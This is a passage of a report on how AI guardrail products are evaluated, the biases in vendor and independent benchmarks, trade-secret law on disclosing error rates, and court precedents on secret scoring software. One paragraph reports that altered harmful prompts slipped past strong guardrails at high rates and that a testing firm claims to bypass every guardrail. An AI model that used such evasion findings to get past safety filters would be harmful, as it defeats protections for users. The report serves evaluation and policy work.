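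The company also chose its rivals' settings. It counted a Lakera result as a block only at levels L1 and L2, although Lakera's default policy flags everything from L1 to L4. At the default, Lakera would have caught at least as many attacks and might have beaten DKnownAI Guard's catch rate, probably with more false alarms. The company counted any Azure severity above zero as a block, which is the most sensitive threshold possible. Li and colleagues did not report the filter strength for Amazon. They may have made these choices in good faith, and they disclosed most of them in an appendix. A fair comparison would have set every product to the same false positive rate, but the levels that Lakera and Microsoft return are too coarse to do this precisely.

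These choices also help explain why Azure caught 84% here and at most 13% in Kang and colleagues' test, and the two results can both be correct. Li and colleagues counted an item as caught if either of two Azure detectors flagged it at any severity, and their collections were built largely from open attacks and harmful requests. Kang and colleagues kept Azure's default settings and tested it on violations of specialised policies.

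Another common advantage is overlap between the test and the vendor's training data. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated a detector from Constellation Network, their employer, on 12,111 items from 16 public benchmarks. They divided the items into five parts, trained the detector on four and tested it on the fifth, then rotated until they had tested every part. The detector never trained on the items it was scored on, but it did train on thousands of others from the same benchmarks. They compared its scores with rivals' published figures, and those rivals' products may not have trained on items from these benchmarks.

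Goehausen and Sousa tried to measure this advantage by leaving one benchmark out of training at a time. When they left out a benchmark built around role-play, the detector scored well below its average on it. The detector hasn't been trained on a new customer's traffic either, so these results are a better guide for buyers than the headline score.

The headline itself is an F1 score of about 98.6%. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. If p is the share of test items that are attacks, a product that flags everything has an F1 of

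2p / (1 + p).

Goehausen and Sousa put this baseline, the score of a detector with no ability, at 84.4%, which means about 73% of their items were attacks. A reader who didn't know the baseline would overestimate what the remaining 14 points show.

They were more careful than most vendors about thresholds. They used one threshold for all 16 benchmarks in the headline result, and for each comparison they adjusted their own false positive rate to match the rival's published one. They acknowledged that making this adjustment on the test items slightly inflates their product's results. For three sets of attacks, however, Lakera had published no false positive rate, so they assumed 1%. Nobody outside Lakera can tell whether its real rate was, say, 0.1%, which would make the comparison unfair to Lakera, or 5%, which would make it unfair to them.

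Vendors also decide which tests to publish. They have little reason to publish a comparison in which a competitor's product does better than their own, so the published comparisons are a biased sample. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) points out that Guardrails AI's index of 24 systems lists the company's own products at the top of most categories.

Even vendors that don't train on public benchmarks know which ones buyers look at. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* (2026) argues that vendors have "almost certainly" made sure their products do well on the major ones, and that inexperienced buyers often ask the vendor how to test its product. Mindgard offers no figures and profits from such doubts because it sells security testing, but the incentive it describes is real.

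Vendor-run tests still have some value, because competitors have the money and motive to look for faults in each other's products. Vendors also sometimes publish results that go against their own interest. Li and colleagues, for example, reported that even their own winning product wrongly flagged about one in ten borderline items.

### Tests by people with nothing to sell

Independent academic tests are fewer, and the early ones had trouble getting access to products. For *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) searched for guardrail products in the summer of 2024 and found 13, nine of them closed-source. They could test only seven because the owners of the other six did not take part. They rated Lakera Guard and the open-source LLM Guard best overall. A vendor that expects to do badly has more reason to decline, so the seven may have been better than the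 market as a whole.

Independent test results have improved since 2025. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) introduced a benchmark called BELLS and reported that specialised guardrails sometimes caught almost nothing, even when a user asked a harmful question directly. General-purpose language models did better when researchers asked them whether a message was harmful. The benchmark's successor, BELLS-O (June 2026), covers 33 systems from 17 developers, including Lakera Guard and general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. For harmful requests and answers, the best specialised guardrails now match the best general-purpose models, with detection rates of 93–96% and similarly low false positive rates, and are about five times faster. General-purpose models still do better on most of the jailbreak datasets, while two dedicated detectors lead on prompt injection. Some of the change since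 2025 may come from the new test items rather than better products.

No guardrail vendor employs any of BELLS-O's authors. The team combined hand-written prompts, items from existing collections and machine-written prompts, then rephrased the machine-written ones so that a detector couldn't recognise the style of the model that wrote them. This makes it less likely that a product does well because it was trained on the test prompts. The team can't rule that out for the items from existing collections, because vendors of closed products don't disclose their training data.

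The weakest part of the test is the small number of harmless requests. There are 300 in the set for screening user requests, all of them clearly harmless. If a product's true false positive rate is r, the chance that it flags none of n harmless messages is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

With r at 1% and n at 300, that chance is about 5%. So a product that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless messages could still have a false positive rate of nearly 1%, or almost 1,000 false alarms a day in the example. To show that a product meets Lakera's target of about 0.1%, a tester would need around 3,000 harmless messages without a single false alarm. Waibl and colleagues ran this part of the test five times, but repeating the same 300 messages doesn't make the sample larger. To check the false positive rates that vendors advertise, testers will need far more ordinary traffic than they have used so far.

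Fixed test sets also understate what a determined attacker can do, because attackers change their approach when an attempt fails. Kang and colleagues took harmful items that five of the strongest guardrails in their test had all caught, and altered them to avoid detection. Between 20% and 93% of the altered items got through, depending on the guardrail. Bedrock and Azure were not among the five. Mindgard says it has been able to bypass every guardrail it has encountered in its work for customers. Those figures make the claim plausible, but Mindgard also uses it to sell its services.

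### What testers can learn with only an account

An outsider can measure a guardrail's false positive and false negative rates without seeing its weights, training data or source code. Hartmann and colleagues measured both rates for five closed services and also found which groups each service treated worst. Waibl and colleagues measured speed and cost as well. These studies are strong evidence that some auditing requires no access to trade secrets.

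Outsiders can check a vendor's own claims in the same way, without access to anything secret. Jigsaw reports AUCs of 97–99% for Perspective on test data held out from training. Hartmann and colleagues measured 97% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but only 70–83% on the other three datasets. Jigsaw's figure was accurate for text like its own but greatly overstated Perspective's performance on those three.

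Small tests are also cheap to run. Microsoft charged $0.40 per 1,000 calls to Azure Content Moderator, so sending it 10,000 messages would have cost $4. Labelling the messages costs far more. Deeper analysis can be slow. Hartmann and colleagues needed two weeks of continuous requests to two of the services to work out which words had caused the errors.

A few disclosures from vendors would make such tests much more useful. A version number and date for each update would let readers tell whether an old result still applies. Finer scores would let testers compare products at the same false positive rate. A list of the public datasets used in training would show readers which test results to distrust. Vendors could disclose all of this without handing over their models, but outsiders still couldn't measure how often a guardrail errs on a particular deployer's traffic.

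## When are scores, thresholds and failure data trade secrets, and can a government still compel disclosure?

A vendor can probably protect a guardrail's detection model, training data and records of missed attacks as trade secrets, but would struggle to protect a plain error rate. A government can often compel disclosure of even a valid trade secret. Whether a disclosure law survives a court challenge depends largely on what information it covers and who can see that information.

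### The legal test

The main US statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue in federal court over stolen secrets. It covers almost any kind of business or technical information that meets two conditions in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021). The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

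Before 2016, the federal definition of a trade secret referred to what "the public" knew. Congress changed it to refer to what is known by people who could profit from the information. A technique that every guardrail engineer knows is therefore not a trade secret, even if few other people know it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), which member states must write into national law, has the same three elements as the US definition: secrecy among people who normally handle such information, commercial value because of that secrecy, and reasonable steps to protect it. Its preamble adds that information can have commercial value if disclosure would harm the holder's "business or financial interests, strategic positions or ability to compete". The US definition has no such wording, which matters for error rates that would embarrass a vendor.

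### Applying the test to a guardrail

Courts don't appear to have ruled on guardrail data yet, so the last column of this table is a prediction.

| Information | Is it secret? | Value to a rival | Likely strength of a trade secret claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score for one message** | The customer that receives it knows it | Almost none | Very weak |
| **Scores in bulk** | Each customer has only its own | Could help to train an imitation | Fair |
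| **Named settings and defaults** | Usually no, because vendors publish them | Little | Very weak |
| **Numerical cut-offs behind the settings** | Usually yes | Little, because they fit only one detector | Doubtful |
| **Overall error rates** | Often unpublished, but outsiders can measure similar figures | Mainly useful in sales pitches | Weak in the US, somewhat better in the EU |
| **Missed and wrongly flagged items** | Mostly yes | High, as training data | Strong |
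| **Weights, training data and rules** | Yes, unless the vendor publishes them | High | Strong |

Sending a score to a customer doesn't automatically end its secrecy, because a company can share a trade secret with people who have agreed to keep it. Guardrails AI, whose terms forbid customers from disclosing data from its platform, could argue that it has taken reasonable measures to keep its scores secret. A vendor that returns scores to anyone with an account, without asking for confidentiality, has a much weaker argument. Both would have more trouble showing that a score has economic value because it is secret, since no rival could profit from learning that a detector rated one customer's refund request L2.

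A collection of millions of scores is different because a rival could use it to train a detector that imitates the original. US law protects compilations, and the EU directive protects information that is secret "as a body" even if people know some of the parts. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the federal appeals court that covers Florida considered a database of life insurance quotes. Anyone could request a single quote online for free, but a competitor had used a bot to collect more than 43 million. The court held that copying on this scale could be misappropriation. A vendor could make the same argument against a rival that harvests its scores, but it would be hard to make against a bank that gives its auditor 500 logged decisions.

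Vendors usually describe their settings in public documentation, as Check Point does for L1 to L4, so the settings aren't secret, though the numerical cut-offs behind them may be. But a cut-off of 0.93 is meaningful only for one detector, so a rival with a different one couldn't do much with it. A fraudster might find it more useful, and a vendor could argue that the phrase "another person who can obtain economic value" in the US definition of a trade secret literally includes fraudsters. However, trade secret law exists mainly to protect companies from unfair competition.

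An overall error rate is harder to classify. Suppose a vendor's internal tests show that its product misses 30% of attacks. Publishing that figure would reduce the vendor's sales, but it wouldn't help a rival build a better detector. The US Supreme Court distinguished these harms in a footnote to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data. When disclosure lets competitors improve their own technology, the owner loses what made the secret valuable. The Court did not regard it as the taking of a trade secret if customers stop buying a product because disclosure revealed its harmful side effects. The footnote dealt with constitutional claims against the government, but its reasoning fits a guardrail's miss rate well.

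Vendors have a better argument in the EU, where harm to business interests can show commercial value. But the directive's preamble also refers to a legitimate interest in keeping the information confidential, and a court might not accept that hiding a product's defects from its buyers is a legitimate interest.

A vendor's trade secret claim is stronger when the figures are more detailed. A table of miss rates by language, attack technique and threshold would show rivals where the vendor's methods work and where they don't, whereas a single pair of error rates from a standard test reveals very little about how the detector works.

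Vendors can also rely on negative know-how, the doctrine that knowledge of what doesn't work can be a trade secret. The official commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will fail. A competitor that learned the result could skip the research. For a guardrail vendor, the doctrine would cover records of training methods that didn't reduce errors, or of rules that caught attacks but blocked too many ordinary customers. It would also help protect a collection of missed attacks, which a rival could use to improve its own detector without paying people to find them.

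Negative know-how, or knowledge of what doesn't work, is a weak basis for keeping summary figures secret, because a rival can't learn from a 10% miss rate which methods to avoid. Vendors also can't use it to claim everything their staff have learned, because the EU directive excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in their normal work. An engineer who changes jobs can still use the knowledge that keyword lists make poor detectors.

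The detector's weights, training data and hand-written rules are the easiest to classify as trade secrets. Lakera's collection of attacks from its game Gandalf is a good example. Each player knows the prompts they typed, but only the company has the whole collection, and a rival would need years or a very popular game to build another.

### Lawful testing and whistleblowing

The United States Code allows others to obtain a company's trade secret through independent derivation or reverse engineering, so owning the secret doesn't give the company a monopoly over the information. The EU directive also permits independent discovery, and it permits observing, studying and testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in the tester's possession. A researcher who sends 10,000 messages to a guardrail and counts the errors has produced a new figure, even if the vendor keeps a similar one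 confidential.

A July 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, makes it easier for testers there to defend themselves against trade secret claims. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, the trial judge had told the jury that the defendant had to prove that it could have lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered the claimed secrets. The appeals court held that this was wrong and ordered a new trial. A vendor that sues a tester in those states therefore can't make the tester prove that the vendor's error rates could have been lawfully discovered.

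Contracts can restrict testing. The EU's permission doesn't cover testers who are under a valid legal duty to limit what they acquire. Under the directive's preamble, a contract can rule out reverse engineering, but other laws may limit such contracts, as the Software Directive sometimes does. The US statute lists reverse engineering as lawful with no exception for contracts, though a vendor can still sue for breach of contract. In practice, a customer that wants to publish its own test results faces more risk from a benchmark clause in its contract than from trade secret law.

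Insiders who disclose trade secrets have some legal protection, but it is narrower in the US. The United States Code's *Economic espionage* chapter gives individuals immunity under trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court document filed under seal. An engineer who learned that a vendor had made up its advertised detection rate could report this to the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising. The immunity wouldn't cover telling a journalist or the vendor's customers. It also probably wouldn't cover an engineer who only thought the product was bad, because selling a weak guardrail isn't in itself illegal.

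The EU directive protects people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" if they act to protect the general public interest. This exception covers more than illegal acts and isn't limited to confidential reports to officials. The directive also protects freedom of expression, including media freedom. A journalist who published proof that a vendor had hidden serious failures would therefore have a good defence in the EU, although national courts would decide its limits.

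### When a government can compel disclosure

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive does not override EU or national rules that require companies to disclose information to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest. It treats disclosure required by law as lawful, but officials who receive secrets remain bound by their duties of confidentiality. What a guardrail vendor must disclose in the EU therefore depends on other legislation, above all the AI Act, which has its own confidentiality rules.

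In the US, vendors can also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* established that a trade secret can be property for this purpose.

Monsanto, a chemical company, had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental test data before it could sell a pesticide. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, the company had spent more than $23.6 million on this data and kept it under tight security. In 1978 Congress let the EPA disclose such data to the public and use one company's data to assess a rival's application. Monsanto sued. The trial court agreed that both practices took the company's property, and reasoned that the EPA's decision to approve a product was enough to reassure the public.

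The Supreme Court largely disagreed. According to Justia's summary, one important factor was whether Monsanto had a "reasonable, investment-backed expectation" that the EPA would keep its data confidential. That depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

| Date of submission | Law on the disclosure of safety data | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| **Before 22 October 1972** | Silent | No |
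| **22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978** | The company could mark data as trade secrets, which the EPA then had to keep confidential | Possibly |
| **After 30 September 1978** | Disclosure allowed | No |

After 1978, Monsanto knew the conditions and chose to submit its data in return for the right to sell a pesticide. Even for the years in between, the company could only seek payment, not stop the government from using or disclosing its data. The Court also said that Monsanto would have no claim over the use of its data for a rival's application if arbitration gave it just compensation (LSU Law, *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*).

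Eighteen years later, tobacco companies won a similar case in the First Circuit, *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law of 1996 required them to list every additive in each brand, in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this "could reduce risks to public health". According to the lead opinion, several companies had tried and failed to work out each other's formulas by chemical analysis. The lists would have made this much easier, and Massachusetts didn't dispute that publication would probably destroy the secrecy of the formulas.

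Two of the three judges ruled against the state, and the court upheld an order that blocked the law. Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* gives two main reasons. The law was poorly designed to protect health, so its speculative benefits didn't justify the enormous loss to the companies. Massachusetts also gave the companies no substantial benefit in exchange for their lists, only permission to sell a product that was already legal.

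The two cases differ in both what the government wanted to disclose and what the companies could expect. Congress allowed disclosure of safety test data but generally kept manufacturing processes confidential, and it barred the EPA from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. Massachusetts wanted the power to publish something close to a recipe, which any competitor could read. Texas required the same kind of brand-by-brand list but prohibited public disclosure of trade secrets, and the tobacco companies complied without challenging the requirement.

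A law requiring guardrail vendors to publish both error rates from a standard test would resemble the 1978 pesticide rule, especially if it applied only to future tests. A law requiring them to publish every missed attack, or the detector's weights, would resemble the Massachusetts law. A law requiring them to send the same records to a regulator that kept them confidential would be closer to the Texas law, and a constitutional challenge to it would probably fail.

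Vendors can answer the comparison with pesticides by pointing out that a guardrail isn't a dangerous chemical and can be sold without a government licence. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the ability to sell ordinary produce as a special benefit that the government could trade for a company's property, and a vendor could say the same about selling software. This argument would help if a law demanded a real trade secret, but it wouldn't make an embarrassing error rate a trade secret.

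### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 has become the main test of these limits for AI companies. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems publicly available to Californians have had to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources and size of the datasets and when the developer collected them. The law covers systems released since 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

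xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day. It argued that a fuller summary would destroy its trade secrets without compensation, and that the law compelled it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. It also called the law unconstitutionally vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

xAI's property claim failed at this stage because the company said too little about its own secrets. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI argued that differences between datasets matter to competition, but didn't allege that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. The judge accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. As Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, report, he found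 that xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" prevented a decision in its favour. A guardrail vendor that simply called its performance data proprietary would have the same problem. It would need to show which figures a rival could use, and how.

Hattingh (2026) had predicted difficulties of this kind in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. A company can say that it filters its data without revealing how, so a high-level summary may not disclose the secret. He also acknowledged, in xAI's favour, that companies can't opt out of a law that covers systems they have already released, and that confidential disclosure to a regulator might meet part of the public's need. The case for confidential disclosure is stronger for guardrails, because some failure data would help attackers.

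xAI's free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Under recent Ninth Circuit precedent, a law that makes a company communicate directly with the public generally has to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, unless the speech is commercial. That rule doesn't cover a duty to report to the government. The judge found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products, so California has to show only that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but an injunction requires showing that success is likely.

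Mandatory disclosure of a guardrail's error rates would probably count as commercial speech too. A miss rate describes how well the product does its job, so it bears more directly on a buyer's choice than a list of training sources, which is only indirect evidence of performance.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the main arguments. xAI says rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California says the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision and the law remained in effect.

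Not all free-speech advocates support xAI. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that require accurate information about commercial products, as long as the laws don't unduly burden the company's own speech (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit also ruled on California's climate disclosure laws on 9 November. It let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. But it temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A vendor's measured error rate looks more like a company's own emissions than a forecast of financial risk, so the ruling is mildly encouraging for anyone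 who wants to require vendors to publish their error rates.

AB 2013 probably doesn't cover most guardrails. Many classify text and generate nothing, and the law exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity. That exemption seems to fit a prompt-injection detector well, but a filter for rude language less well.

### State laws on frontier developers

Several newer state laws reduce the conflict by letting companies withhold trade secrets from what they publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. This requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations.

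SB 53 has specific rules on redaction and retention:

- A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law.
- It must describe the character of the redaction and the justification for it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.
- It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

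New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with revenue above $500 million. The legislature's 2025 version allowed redactions to protect trade secrets, public safety and privacy, among other reasons, but required developers to keep the unredacted document for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. Amendments in 2026 rewrote the Act to resemble SB 53, very probably with the same five-year rule.

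Hattingh expects SB 53 and RAISE to be safer from constitutional challenge than AB 2013, because they exempt trade secrets and deal with more serious dangers. He also warns that the exemption creates new problems. An obvious one is that the developer decides what counts as a secret, so a reader who sees a blacked-out paragraph can't tell whether it contains a valuable method or an embarrassing test result. The retention rule helps a little, because the state can still seek the missing text if it investigates later.

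Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can examine material that a company would never publish, so audits can provide some assurance about what the public doesn't see.

None of these three laws binds a company just because it sells guardrails. Most specialist vendors are far too small to be covered, and a detector that has to check every message quickly takes far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some large frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Google, also supply guardrails, but their duties under these laws concern catastrophic risks from their frontier models and don't cover how often a bank's filter misses a scam.

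### Federal purchasing rules

The US government could also obtain guardrail data as a customer, but no federal purchasing rule appears to require vendors to supply thresholds or error rates. The closest rule is probably a December 2025 White House budget office memo on buying large language models, issued to carry out an executive order against ideological bias in AI. The memo directs agencies to obtain basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a model or system card. Agencies can request more, including evaluation results and details of controls added to a model, which might include guardrails. The executive order directs officials to avoid requiring model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

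An agency could still require a vendor to disclose error rates as a term of its contract. Vendors would have little constitutional ground to object, because they could decline the sale, and the agency could agree to keep the figures confidential.

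## What happened when makers of risk-scoring tools claimed secrecy?

The closest precedents for a guardrail vendor's secrecy claim involve software that scores people. Such programs estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime, how strongly DNA on a weapon points to a suspect, or how much a teacher raises test results. In the American cases, hardly anyone disputed that the software was a trade secret. The parties argued over whether the people it affected could examine it anyway, and courts reached different conclusions.

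| Dispute | What the maker withheld | Who asked for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loomis** (Wisconsin, 2016) | How the COMPAS program weighs its factors | A convicted man seeking a new sentencing hearing | Judges may use the score with written warnings. The weights stayed secret |
| **Chubbs** (California, 2015) | Source code of the DNA program TrueAllele | A murder defendant | The code stayed secret |
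| **Pickett** (New Jersey, 2021) | TrueAllele's source code and development records | A murder defendant | The defence could examine them under a protective order |
| **Forensic Statistical Tool** (New York, 2016–17) | Source code of a city lab's DNA program | A defendant in a gun case, then journalists | The code became public and revealed an undisclosed change |
| **Houston teachers** (Texas, 2017) | Software behind the EVAAS teacher score | Teachers and their union | The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't check |
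| **Dun & Bradstreet Austria** (EU, 2025) | How a credit score came about | A customer refused a phone contract | People have a right to an explanation, and an authority or court weighs disputed secrets |

### Loomis: warnings in place of the formula

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The sentencing judge received Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. It gives three scores from 1 to 10, for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation.

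Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, refused to disclose how the program weighs its factors. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the sentencing judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could correct a wrong answer or offer other evidence that the scores were too high. This would have helped if the report had listed too many arrests, but not if the program gave arrests too much weight.

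The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence, a requirement that the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) quotes in full. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry these warnings:

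- Northpointe has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how the program weighs factors and sets scores.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

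A judge who reads these warnings learns to be careful but still doesn't know how much to discount a score of 8. An error rate for Wisconsin offenders would have been more useful, and the state could have measured it without Northpointe's formula by comparing offenders' scores with whether they went on to reoffend.

Researchers elsewhere had already tested COMPAS. A New York study found its predictions satisfactory. A 2007 review for California found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, but a 2010 study found that its general scale met the usual standard of accuracy and its violence scale did not. The news organisation ProPublica analysed data on 10,000 defendants in Florida and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed that analysis. All these groups could measure errors without knowing the tool's secret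 weights, though the secrecy made the causes harder to find.

### TrueAllele: one program, two rulings

DNA from a crime scene often comes from several people, in amounts too small for an analyst to separate by eye. Programs such as TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, use statistical models to produce a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed) / (probability of the same data if an unrelated person did).

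A ratio far above 1 is evidence against the suspect. The result depends on assumptions about things like contamination and missing fragments, and programmers build many of these assumptions into the code.

Prosecutors in California charged Martell Chubbs with a murder committed in 1977. One laboratory estimated that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans, Chubbs's group, would match the main DNA profile from the crime scene. Cybergenetics then used its TrueAllele software and reported a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion. The defence pointed to the gap between the two figures and asked for TrueAllele's source code. The trial judge ordered its disclosure under a protective order, and when the prosecution still refused, he excluded the TrueAllele results.

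In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the California Court of Appeal reversed the order to disclose Cybergenetics' code. The judges held that a defendant who wants a trade secret must specifically show that it is relevant and necessary to the defence, even if a protective order would cover it. The defence's DNA expert had said that examining the code was the only satisfactory way to judge the analysis, but he hadn't explained what he would do with it. Cybergenetics had disclosed its method and offered to run further tests on a limited set of the defence's data.

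Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, so no jury weighed the software, and received a sentence of seven years and eight months, according to slides from Cybergenetics (2022). The slides also list results from nine methods and programs on the Chubbs data. All nine pointed to Chubbs, but their ratios ranged from 10,000 to TrueAllele's 1.62 quintillion. The vendor chose to publish this comparison, so it isn't independent evidence, but it shows how strongly the ratio depends on the choice of program. Anyone with access to the programs could make the same comparison without seeing their code.

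Corey Pickett had more success six years later. He was accused of a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and TrueAllele linked him to a revolver and a ski mask. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code, test records, bug reports and change logs under a protective order. The trial court had to decide whether the new technique was reliable enough for a jury to hear about it, and the appellate judges thought it couldn't do so properly if the defence had to accept the company's assurances.

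New Jersey's test was similar to California's in that Pickett also had to show a specific need, but his lawyers had much better evidence. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer who had already reviewed the code of two rival programs, submitted 24 pages on what he would inspect and why. By 2021 the defence could also point to faults in both programs. New Jersey's highest court had previously ordered a breathalyser company to disclose its code, and a review of that code had also found significant errors.

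The ruling put New Jersey in a minority. The judges counted 18 courts that had refused an independent review of TrueAllele's code. They criticised many of those decisions for relying on one another and on studies involving TrueAllele's co-founder, Mark Perlin. In *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018), as summarised by Justia, an appeals court told a trial judge to deny a defendant access to a rival program, STRmix, along with its code and its developer's internal validation studies.

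### What a protective order lets an expert do

Cybergenetics had offered Pickett's expert a look at the code before the ruling. The two sides disagreed over the terms.

| | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Setting** | A time and place of the company's choice, under supervision and on video | A stand-alone computer that the company supplies |
| **Notes** | By hand only, and the company keeps them | Notes, excerpts and screenshots for the expert's report |
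| **Tools** | No phone, camera or storage device, and no way to run the code | Any software the inspection needs |
| **Rivals** | No one who develops or has an interest in competing software | No one who develops or has a commercial interest in competing software |
| **Breach** | An automatic $1 million penalty | Civil and criminal sanctions |

Both versions kept the code away from competitors, so the disagreement was about whether the inspection would be useful. Perlin had estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read TrueAllele's 170,000 lines. He meant this as a reason not to inspect the code, but the judges took it as proof that an expert couldn't review it with a pen and a pad of paper.

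The company dropped a few conditions, including the surrender of notes, but kept the automatic penalty. The prosecution also wanted the defence to carry $3 million of insurance. The appeals court found no case with terms as strict. It pointed out that a model order for patent cases in Northern California, which often involve valuable code, contains no automatic penalty. It left the details to the trial judge.

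Access to TrueAllele has since improved in at least one dispute. Reviewers who began with pen and paper later won an electronic copy they could run and test, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). The Pickett ruling is not evidence that TrueAllele contains errors, because the judges ordered the review before anyone outside the company had examined the code.

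### What New York's code revealed

New York City's crime lab created a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and used it in about 1,350 cases, starting in 2011. The lab is a public agency, but it called the code proprietary and for years refused to show it to defence experts, even under a protective order.

Some defence lawyers tried to rebuild FST from its published description. According to CSAFE, a forensic statistics research centre, their version often gave the same answers as the original but sometimes gave different ones. When the answers differed, the lawyers couldn't tell whether the mistake was in their program or the lab's.

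In July 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the lab to give the defence in a federal gun case the code for FST, its DNA analysis software, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. FST had given ratios of 156 for the defendant's DNA on one gun and 66 million for another. Adams reviewed the code and wrote that "the correctness of the behavior of the FST software should be seriously questioned". A protective order barred him and the lawyers from sharing their findings until October 2017, when Caproni lifted it at ProPublica's request. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that the lab did not oppose publication but still defended its science and called Adams's criticisms cosmetic.

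The main discovery was a function that the lab had never disclosed. FST compared DNA at 15 locations, and the function discarded a location if the frequencies of the variants found there added up to 97% or more in any of four reference populations. The lab added the function within months of starting casework in 2011, after finding a problem with the program's mathematics. It did not tell the state commission that had approved the earlier version, because it believed the change did not affect the method.

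In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) ran the program with the function on and off to measure its effect. The function discarded data in 104 (24%) of the 439 samples from the lab's own validation study. They compared 40 of the affected samples with 700 people whose DNA was not in them. In five of these 28,000 comparisons, the program falsely linked the person to the sample only when the function was on.

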